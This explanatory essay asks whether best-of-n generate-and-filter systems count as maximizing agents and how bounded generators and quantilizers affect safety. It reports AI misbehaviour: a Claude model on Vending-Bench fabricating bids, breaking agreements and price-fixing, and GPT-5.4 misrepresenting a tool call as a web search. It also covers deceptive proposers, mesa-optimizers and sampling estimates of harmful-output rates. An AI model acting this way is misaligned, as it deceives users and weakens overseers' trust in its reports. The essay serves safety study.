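# Whether Bounded Generators with an Argmax Filter Form a Maximizing Agent

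## How a generate-and-filter system works and what is in dispute

A generate-and-filter system produces many candidate answers to a request, gives each one a numerical score, and returns the candidate with the highest score. Programmers use such systems to write code, mathematicians use them to look for constructions and counterexamples, and AI companies use them to improve their models' benchmark results. The generator, or proposer, produces candidates (plans, designs, programs) without choosing among them. The scorer, which may be a formula, a trained model or a set of tests, assigns the scores. The argmax filter returns the candidate with the highest score, and is named after "arg max", the mathematical term for the input that makes a function largest. The three parts together are called the composite.

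Safety researchers have long worried about AI systems that maximize, meaning systems that search for whatever action best achieves a goal, however strange that action is. A composite can produce very strong results even though no part of it searches this way. People disagree about whether the composite as a whole is still a maximizing agent, and about whether a gentler filter would make it safe.

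### The pipeline

The most common version is best-of-n. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the system takes a request x, draws n outputs y₁, …, yₙ independently from one language model, computes a reward r(x, yₖ) for each, and returns the output with the highest reward. The model itself never changes. With n = 1 the system is just the generator, and a larger n makes high-reward outputs more likely. The paper's smallest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, with a higher reward for 1. The system returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, or one half with one draw and about one in a thousand with ten.

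Most scores allow partial credit, and for these the gain comes from variation between tries. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. On average, one run picked at random scores 5.4 and the better of two scores 7.1. The best of all five scores 9. The result improves because the system discards more of the weaker runs, not because any run gets better.

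The pool is the set of candidates that a system draws and compares on one occasion. A filter can only return something from the pool, and the pool can only contain outputs in the generator's support, meaning those the generator can produce, however rarely. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes this point about best-of-n, noting that selection can make a rare output common but that every output it returns came from the unmodified generator.

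*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes three variations on the generate-and-filter design. Some systems score each candidate several times and combine the results. Others score partial solutions and extend only the promising ones. A third kind gives some of the candidates back to the model to merge and improve. The last two let earlier candidates influence later ones, while plain best-of-n generates candidates, scores them and returns one without any such feedback.

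### A fund with a thousand proposers

For example, a fund that wants to back one small business might ask 1,000 language-model proposers for one modest business plan each. Each proposer works alone, without information about the other plans or how the fund will choose. A forecasting model then estimates each plan's profit, and the fund backs the plan with the highest forecast. If the proposers are copies of one model with the same instructions, this is best-of-n with n = 1,000.

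Most of the plans are unremarkable. A few would earn hundreds of times as much as the median plan, and a few would do damage that a profit forecast does not measure. The figures below are invented, but they represent the problem fairly.

| Kind of plan | Share of all plans the generator produces | Forecast profit | Damage to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | under $150,000 (median of all plans: $50,000) | none |
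| Strong | 4.5% | $150,000 to $1 million | none |
| Runaway success | 0.3% | $10 million to $20 million | none |
| Harmful | 0.2% | $10 million to $20 million | $30 million |

The score here is the forecast profit. The filter uses only this estimate, so it picks a plan forecast to earn $300,000 over one forecast to earn $290,000, even if the second would really have earned twice as much. Wahi builds a small model of this with five possible outputs, each with a true value and a score between 0 and 1. One output has a true value of 0.90 and a score of 0.80, while another has a true value of 0.40 and a score of 0.92, so a filter that compares the two returns the worse one. Whether a single score is adequate depends on the task. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) notes that best-of-n assumes a reliable score for each complete candidate, which is natural for code and arithmetic but less so for tasks where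 a candidate can be partly right and partly wrong. Business plans usually belong to the second group.

The second column of the table shows the base distribution, which is how often the generator produces each output without filtering. A fund that asked for one plan and backed it without reading it would back a harmful one about once in 500 tries. A pool of 1,000 plans contains two harmful ones on average, but roughly one pool in seven contains none.

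Hidden harm is damage that an output causes but its score does not count. For example, a plan for logistics software and a plan for a cheap solvent process might each have a forecast profit of $12 million, but the solvent process will also ruin a town's water at a cost of $30 million. Both plans score 12 and rank equally, although counting everyone affected, the first is worth $12 million and the second loses $18 million. Hidden harm is different from a bad forecast, because the profit estimate for the solvent plan may be exactly right.

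Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model is told to maximize its ending bank balance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, lists that balance as the test's single headline measure. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The balance reflects such conduct only where it costs or earns money. Because the test used a single agent told to maximize the balance, with no pool and no filter, it is evidence about what a profit score leaves out, not about how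 composites behave.

The last term is convex payoff, a payoff in which each further gain in performance is worth more than the last. Say a product 10% better than its rivals earns $50,000, one 20% better earns $500,000, and one 30% better takes the whole market and earns $15 million. A fund facing these payoffs should favor risk, because a product certain to be 20% better earns $500,000, while one with an equal chance of being 10% or 30% better has the same average quality but earns about $7.5 million on average. Much research and engineering has a payoff of this general kind. Wang and colleagues chose tasks where only the best solution matters, such as the fastest version of a program or a finished proof, and ninety-nine failed attempts at a proof use up only computing time.

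### Why anyone builds this way

The alternative is to build one capable system and tell it to make as much money as possible. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes what could go wrong with an agent tasked with making money on the stock market and with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The goal omits something the operators care about, and a strong enough search will find strategies that exploit the omission. A thousand proposers asked for modest plans look less dangerous, because none of them has a stake in which plan is chosen and most of their plans will resemble ones people have already written.

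Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, has made a broader case for dividing the work. In his "open agency" model, generative models produce diverse plans on request, separate critics help people select among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps. Most of the plans are discarded. He contrasts this with a single opaque agent that forms its own plans internally and acts on them, possibly against opposition. Drexler's model has more safeguards than the fund, which has one scorer and no one checking it. He also warns that his model describes roles, and that a very capable system could fill any of them. Dividing the labour therefore does not by itself make a proposer limited. "Limited" could also refer to a proposer's skill, its foresight or the scope of its instructions.

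Caution usually reduces performance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave up much of the deceptive conduct the company had seen in earlier Claude models, though it still took part in some price-fixing, and that it was also worse at making money. The models differ in other ways too, so better behaviour may not explain the whole drop. Still, a designer who expects restrained proposers to reduce performance will want a way to recover it. Filtering, which leaves the generator unchanged and uses more computing power instead, is the obvious candidate.

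There is good evidence that this works, at least for skill. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared a small coding model (7 billion parameters) with a larger one from the same family (32 billion). The small model got eight tries at each problem, and the large model got one. A selector ran the tests available to it on the small model's programs, kept those that passed, and returned the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

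| Benchmark | Small model, eight tries | Large model, one try |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

Even so, the small model's eight tries took less time than the large model's one. Wang and colleagues found larger effects on harder work. On their task of formalizing a mathematical theorem, scored out of 100, a single agent running a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 3.5, while the best of 100 such agents scored 19.0. When agents worked in teams of ten, the best of eight teams scored 52.0. The best of five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol, at the same total price, scored 47.9. The teams won that comparison on four of eight tasks.

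The gains from repeated sampling are limited. In the tests by Galanti and colleagues, an even smaller model with 3 billion parameters still trailed the large one on two of the four benchmarks after eight tries. Wang and colleagues found that 50 lone agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. A good candidate also doesn't help if the scorer cannot recognize it, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about repeated sampling in general. In trials where the model had to write its own tests, Galanti and colleagues traced many of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench to tests that could not tell right programs from wrong ones.

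The proposers in these experiments were weak but not necessarily modest. The experiments show that filtering can make up for missing skill, but they did not measure whether the composite stayed as harmless as its parts.

### Systems in use

Companies already run pipelines like the fund's. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The score rose to 82.0% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest.

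Google's AlphaEvolve works on a larger scale. Language models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and a database chooses which programs go into later prompts (Google DeepMind, 2025). That feedback makes it more than best-of-n. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026), the customer supplies a starting program and an evaluation script that returns one or more numbers to maximize. The payments company Klarna used the system on one of its training pipelines, and AlphaEvolve went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Klarna's engineers say the result doubled the pipeline's throughput with rewrites no engineer would have tried. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google built one of the system's circuit designs, which its chief scientist Jeff Dean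 called counterintuitive, into its next generation of AI chips.

### Two questions

People disagree about whether the composite is a maximizing agent. Someone who saw only the fund's choices might well think it is. The fund picks the plan with the highest profit forecast from every pool, and if it ranked plans by forecast jobs created instead, its choices would shift to match without any change to the proposers. On this view, the goal lies in the selection criterion. Internally, however, the system is a thousand short documents and a sorting step. No part of it works out how to make money and then does it, and the filter cannot find a better plan that no proposer wrote. The answer matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what maximizing agents tend to do, such as seizing resources that would help with almost any goal. If the composite is not one, those arguments may not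 apply to it.

The other question is whether a filter that chooses from a top quantile keeps the system safe when only the extremes pay. Instead of taking the single best plan, the fund could pick at random from the top 5% of what its proposers produce, ranked by forecast. In a pool of 1,000, that is roughly the top fifty, and the best plan would be chosen one time in fifty. Taylor calls this kind of rule a quantilizer, and she proved a limit on how much expected harm it can add to what the unfiltered proposers would do. But the fund's payoff is convex. In the invented figures, a typical top fifty holds three runaway successes, two harmful plans and forty-five that are merely strong, so a random pick will usually miss the runaway successes. The fund will therefore be tempted to cut 5% to 1%, and then to 0.1%.

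One can answer either question without answering the other. A composite that is not an agent could still give the fund the solvent plan, with the same harm to the town's water.

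## What it means for a generator to be bounded

The fund hopes that a thousand limited proposers will be safer than one capable system told to make money. That depends on how they are limited. People call a proposer "bounded" if it aims only for a good enough result, considers only the next step, lacks skill, very rarely produces harmful plans, or cannot produce them at all. Only the last of these properties still fully holds after an argmax filter is applied.

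### Modest aims

A proposer has bounded ambition if it stops looking once it finds a result that is good enough. If the fund asks each proposer for a plan that will earn at least $100,000, the solvent plan easily meets that request. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize, objects to "at least" goals in general because maximizing satisfies them too. The project mostly studies goals of hitting a target exactly.

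An exact target restrains a single proposer, but a filter that picks the plan with the highest forecast undoes much of that restraint. Suppose every proposer aims for exactly $100,000, and the forecasts follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $20,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the fund would typically back a plan forecast to earn about $165,000. If the forecasts had a heavier tail, the overshoot could be far larger.

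Modest aims also don't limit side effects. A plan can earn a modest $100,000 by dumping waste in a river. In a more extreme example from SatisfIA, an agent must return the Earth's expected average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could do this by randomizing, with carefully chosen odds, between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. To address this, the project adds separate safety criteria for choosing among the many ways to meet a target, which the fund's filter lacks.

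### Short horizons

A proposer has a bounded horizon if it considers only near-term results. The fund could ask for plans that cover only the first three months of a business. But if its scorer forecasts profit over ten years, the filter will pick the three-month plan with the highest ten-year forecast. For example, one proposer might suggest giving away accounting software because that attracts users quickly. It never considered that these users will find it hard to leave, so the company can triple its prices in year four. A good ten-year forecast would still include the profit from that increase.

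One method for safety testing works in a similar way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces some rare failure. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this method, every token is an ordinary draw from the original model, but an outside procedure periodically moves the sampling budget toward partial texts that look more likely to end in the failure. This is more powerful than best-of-n, which can select only from complete texts and so needs one that happens to end the right way.

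So a short horizon does give some protection under best-of-n. Proposers that ignore the long run will rarely write a plan that loses money for three years to corner a market, so the filter will rarely have one to choose.

### Limited skill

Bounded capability is the limit that a large pool most clearly offsets. Galanti and colleagues' small coding model roughly matched a larger one when it had eight tries. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) allowed thousands of tries and compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, one trained model solved 96% on its first attempt and the original solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per puzzle. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original overtook the trained model, solving 93.3% within 8,192 attempts to the trained model's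 83.3%. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, which is equivalent to having a scorer that always recognizes a correct answer.

Price can also favor the weaker model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two Claude models to search for prompts that would draw out harmful answers. In one of their examples, taking ten times as many prompts from the cheaper model worked better than spending the same money on the stronger one.

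If one draw succeeds with probability s, the probability that n independent draws include at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. In the fund's figures, 0.3% of plans are runaway successes, so a pool of 1,000 contains at least one about 95% of the time. But if a plan needs ten separate insights, and a proposer has each one time in ten, the plan turns up once in ten billion draws, and a pool of 1,000 has about a one in ten million chance of containing it. Pools therefore make up for a low success rate much better than for a negligible one. Wu and colleagues also found tasks on which the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts they tried.

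The formula also applies to bad plans. The fund might rely on its proposers being too unskilled to devise a clever fraud. If 0.3% of their plans are clever frauds anyway, most pools will contain one.

Modest aims, short horizons and limited skill therefore all protect the fund by making some plans rare in the base distribution. How well this protects the fund depends on how much it matters that those plans are rare rather than impossible.

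### Rare and impossible

For safety purposes, a generator has bounded support if every harmful output has a probability of exactly zero. The fund could arrange this by replacing open-ended proposals with a form. Each proposer would pick one of ten trades, one of twenty towns and one of two sizes, which makes 400 possible plans, and the fund's staff would read all 400 in advance. Any filter, applied to a pool of any size, would return one of those 400. If all of them are harmless, so is the result, even if the scorer is badly wrong. However, the fund would lose nearly all the runaway successes, since few of them fit on a form. The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time, so forty bakeries that are each harmless might still ruin one another if the fund opens them all in the same town.

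Bounded probability is a weaker condition, because harmful outputs are rare but still possible. In the fund's figures, they are 0.2% of all plans. But their forecasts cover the same range as those of the runaway successes, so they make up 40% of the plans forecast to earn over $10 million. If forecasts have the same distribution in both groups, the best plan in a pool of 1,000 is harmful about 40% of the time. Selection therefore raises the risk about 200-fold, and it could have raised it further, since best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by up to n.

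Language models usually have bounded probability and lack bounded support. At each step, a model computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token gets some probability. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is never zero either. Wu and colleagues and Wahi both conclude that a model's support includes every finite text its generation rules allow, although many of these texts are too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

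Safety training lowers the probability of harmful texts, but not to zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the training. For each request, they first generated one response by choosing the most likely token at every step, then drew 10,000 random responses.

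| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models are small, and another model judged which answers were harmful. With 10,000 tries per request, even occasional false alarms by the judge would inflate the last column. Still, the gap between the columns is large, and a designer who saw only the single responses would think most of these models nearly harmless.

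Some sampling rules do remove outputs from a generator's support. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the common ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words at each step, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words that together hold a share p of the probability. Both rules give every other word a probability of zero. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received a factual record in its context and a yes-or-no question about it, and the answer it favored was measured before sampling. Some sampling rules made the false answer impossible, although the model had given it some probability. When the deployment sampler left the false answer possible, about one in five responses was false.

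However, these rules only remove unlikely text, and harmful text can be likely. The solvent plan is ordinary business prose, and each word is a reasonable continuation of the words before it. Truncation would probably leave it in the pool while removing some strange plans that were good.

### Certifying a low rate

A fund that relies on harmful plans being rare needs to know how rare they are. The obvious test is to draw many plans and check each for harm. If the true rate is p, then n independent draws contain no harmful plan with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So after n clean draws, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

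| Rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Chance that a pool of 1,000 contains a harmful plan at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 0.1% |

To be confident that at least 99% of its pools contain nothing harmful, the fund needs 300,000 clean plans, or 300 times the pool size. The ratio stays the same for larger pools, so a fund that moves to pools of a million needs 300 million clean plans. Someone also has to check all these plans for the kind of damage that the profit forecast leaves out.

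The result applies only to the prompt that the fund tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of their harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" about once in a million tries. For the worst rewording, which asked how such beliefs "can be most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. If the fund certified its proposers on requests for "modest" plans and later asked for "ambitious" ones, it would have to test them again.

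Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs about whether a model's harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot double the odds in favor of the lower rate when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur still sees value in such tests. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 clean prompts are enough to meet the usual 95% standard. Skilled attackers can also provide much more evidence per attempt. If an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts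 in Kaur's one-in-1,000 comparison.

Published results sometimes give too little information for even this arithmetic. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% rate reported without a number of trials or a rounding rule does not establish that a developer saw zero failures.

### Estimating rare outputs from fewer samples

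Direct counting takes so many resources that researchers have looked for shortcuts, while OpenAI has tried to make the counting itself more realistic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying real conversations with a new model and measuring how often it misbehaves. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the company says the method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a test of one million. The full paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also reports larger errors. For example, GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, and did so 21 times as often as predicted.

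Importance sampling can estimate rates too low to measure by counting. The tester builds an altered model that misbehaves often, samples from it, and gives each harmful output a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Harmless outputs get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all samples estimates the original rate. Angell and colleagues altered their models by shifting internal activations, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters instead and estimated events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the tests that were easiest to check, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

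The weakness of importance sampling is poor coverage. If the altered model produces solvent plans but hardly ever produces frauds, the estimate will usually miss the frauds. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such altered models represent the original's bad behavior, using a billion labeled responses from a small model as the reference. None of the methods tested was both representative and light on computation. Writing a special prompt took little computation but gave unrepresentative examples. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behavior caught up with the lighter methods only after about a million runs of the model, and it requires first finding those examples, which is the computation everyone wants to avoid.

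Other researchers extrapolate from small samples. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that each of a few hundred prompts would produce a bad output, and found that the highest of these chances grows predictably with the number of prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers using only a model's responses. They needed as few as 200 evaluations because they moved step by step toward more severe cases. Their estimates varied a lot with the distribution of prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

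These methods improve on counting, but a tenfold error still matters a great deal to a composite. If the fund estimates that one plan in 100,000 is harmful and the true rate is one in 10,000, almost 10% of its pools will contain a harmful plan, instead of 1%. All of the methods also need some way to recognize a bad output. That is easy for an overlong answer, but much harder for a business plan whose damage only an environmental engineer would notice.

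### Pools of different proposers

So far all the proposers have been copies of one model. A fund might mix models from several developers to get more varied plans. The composite's support is then the union of the proposers' supports, so one unrestricted proposer is enough for the composite to lose a guarantee that holds for all the others.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 proposers can only fill in the form, which allows 400 plans, all harmless and none forecast to earn over $150,000. The last proposer writes freely and always suggests something like the solvent process, forecast to earn $12 million. It supplies 0.1% of the plans and wins every time. Its developer may just have trained it to win such contests, so it need not be malicious. An auditor who read 100 plans at random from one pool of 1,000 would miss its plan nine times in ten.

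Averaging would dilute a bad proposer's influence. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) tested systems in which several language models answer a question and a final model merges their answers. Making one contributing model deceptive lowered the system's win rate by roughly 4.5 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the final model and the measure, but the system kept most of its quality. An argmax filter selects one candidate instead of merging them, so if a bad proposer's candidate scores highest, it becomes the whole output.

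The fund could screen its proposers before admitting them. *You're Hired* (2026) tested this kind of screening by putting misaligned models, with innocuous one-line descriptions, in a pool of ten from which various methods picked teams of four. Some of the methods that tested the models' abilities or observed their behavior avoided the misaligned models better than random choice did. Screening for ability should help when the misaligned models are also weak, but the free-writing proposer would pass easily because it is the best of the thousand by the fund's own measure.

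Even a single language model is in some sense a mixed pool, because it learned to write from a huge number of people. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn imagines asking a model for plans by a good and capable person. Most samples may fit that description, but drawing more samples and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen plan imitates someone less trustworthy, or a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

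## What it takes to be a maximizing agent

The fund's software draws 1,000 plans, forecasts the profit of each, returns the plan with the highest forecast and stops. Researchers have proposed at least seven tests for whether a system like this is a maximizing agent. The software passes some easily, fails others, and passes one only if it forecasts profit in a particular way.

### What the system returns

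By the simplest definition, a system maximizes a score f over a set of options S if it always returns an option x with f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in S. This is close to the usual view in economics and decision theory, which *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes as an agent selecting a policy to optimize an objective.

The composite follows this rule by construction if S is the pool, but usually doesn't if S is everything the generator could write. In the fund's figures, a pool of 1,000 contains about five plans with forecasts between $10 million and $20 million. If those forecasts are spread evenly over the range, the best of the five averages about $18.3 million, although the generator can write plans that would score $20 million.

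The rule is also very easy to satisfy. A fund that keeps the best plan in its pool follows the rule fully, whether the pool holds one plan, two, or a million. A system can therefore satisfy the rule and still return only ordinary plans.

Another definition counts a system as a maximizer if its behavior fits some utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. This definition comes from coherence arguments. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry. A trader can lead them through these swaps forever, collecting three cents each round. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the usual lesson that, whatever you care about, you do best by assigning it consistent numerical values and maximizing their expected sum. Some people have inferred that highly capable AI systems will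 be maximizers, with the dangers that implies.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to that inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's argument. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't show that a system has goals. Even a creature that just twitches around maximizes some utility function. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, we can always choose one that ranks what the creature actually did above everything else it might have done.

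The composite passes this test too, but so would a fund that chose plans by how many commas they contain. A stricter test is whether the fund's choices fit one particular utility function, forecast profit. They do if the scorer is fixed, because a ranking by a single number can't contain a cycle. But a language model may score the same plan differently each time. The fund might then pick plan A over B, B over C and C over A, and no fixed ranking would explain all three choices.

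*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but argues that what matters is whether treating a system as a maximizer helps explain it. The description "it picks the highest profit forecast" is short and predicts the fund's choices very well. A utility function for the twitching creature would have to list every twitch, so it would be no shorter than a record of the behavior and would predict nothing new.

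### How well a goal predicts the choices

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this kind of usefulness. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes the system pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence, and the other is a uniform guess.

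For a single choice among k options, the first prediction is again a softmax, this time over expected utilities:

P(d) = exp(β U(d)) / Σ exp(β U(d′))

where U(d) is the expected utility of option d and β represents competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. A large positive β makes the best option nearly certain, and a large negative β does the same for the worst. Of all the ways to choose that achieve a given expected utility, this is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The measure is the average log probability that the best-fitting β gives to the system's actual choices, minus the average log probability from a uniform guess, which is log(1/k). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

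In the paper's example, a mouse can move toward a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting prediction scores −0.50 and a uniform guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two options.

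The same calculation works for best-of-n. Suppose the generator is equally likely to write either of two plans, and one earns more than the other. As with the model that outputs 0 or 1, the system returns the better one with probability p = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The measure is then ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning the better plan | Goal-directedness toward profit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
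| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.69 |

With ten draws, the composite is nearly as goal-directed as two options allow, although each draw alone shows no goal at all.

However, the result depends on how often the generator writes the better plan, because the baseline is a uniform guess and not the base distribution. Without a filter, a generator that writes the better plan only 10% of the time scores 0.37 nats, the same as one that writes it 90% of the time, because the measure also counts a reliable preference for the worse option as evidence of a goal. With a filter that picks from seven draws, the first generator's system returns the better plan 52% of the time. The fund is then much better at making money, but its goal-directedness score falls to about 0.001.

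MacDermott and colleagues mention that part of this problem could be fixed by giving a negative score to any system that does worse than random. The filter would then raise the score from −0.37 to just above zero. Isolating the filter's own contribution would also require replacing the uniform guess with the base distribution.

The measure also depends on how hard the goal is and which outcomes we consider. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small simulated world where an agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score of the optimal behavior fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached the goal anyway. Similarly, if a fund would find a plan worth at least $20,000 anyway, finding one is little evidence that it was aiming for one. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness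 toward the text it outputs would not tell us much, since a flexible enough utility function makes any deterministic system look perfectly directed toward its own actions. For the fund, we should measure goal-directedness toward the profit a plan earns, not toward the plan's wording.

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. The funds with two and ten draws use the same criterion but score 0.13 and 0.69, respectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for language-model agents, which may fail at a task because they can't do it rather than because they lack the goal. It supplements behavioral tests with probes meant to extract information about the goal from the model's internal activations. A composite is much easier to inspect, because its scorer is a separate component that anyone with access can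 examine.

### What happens inside

Some researchers think internal structure should decide the question anyway. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition because it runs no search. It keeps water in the bottle reliably, but only because a human designer searched for a shape that would.

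The composite meets the criteria because it has a set of possible plans, an explicit score for each, and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring one. Neither the generator nor the scorer has all three on its own, so the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the software only wrote plans and the fund's staff ranked them by hand, the optimizer would be the software and the staff together.

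Hubinger and colleagues were mostly concerned with mesa-optimizers, which are learned models, such as neural networks, that run their own search because training happened to produce one. The composite isn't a mesa-optimizer, because people designed its search, but one of its proposers could be. A proposer trained to win contests like the fund's might internally search for whatever text the scorer rates highest. The composite would then contain a second search that the fund wouldn't know about.

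This definition sets no minimum strength, so a pool of two is enough. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and the definition assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process can try any of the options, get feedback on each, and then output one. Discarding an option wastes only the effort of evaluating it. In control, a process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, because each turn it makes affects which turns remain possible.

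A filter is Demski's most basic example of selection. It is a weak form of selection because it runs only once, whereas natural selection gets its power from repetition. The composite doesn't do any control, because it has no sensors to track how the business is going and can't adjust the plan after returning it.

The two kinds often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it plays a single game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Demski notes that using search this way is the best method we know for building very powerful controllers. A fund that ran its filter every morning on the latest accounts would have the same structure, and could steer a business for years with a component that only picks from a list.

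Demski also notes that selection usually works on a model of the world, while a controller succeeds or fails in the world itself. The fund might select very well by its own forecasts and still lose money on every plan. Demski is unsure how fundamental the distinction is, and suggests that it may partly describe two ways of analyzing a system instead of two kinds of system. We could, for instance, treat the fund's choice as a single attempt to found a good business and judge it by the result. But analyzing it this way wouldn't let the composite respond if the business did badly.

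### What happens when something changes

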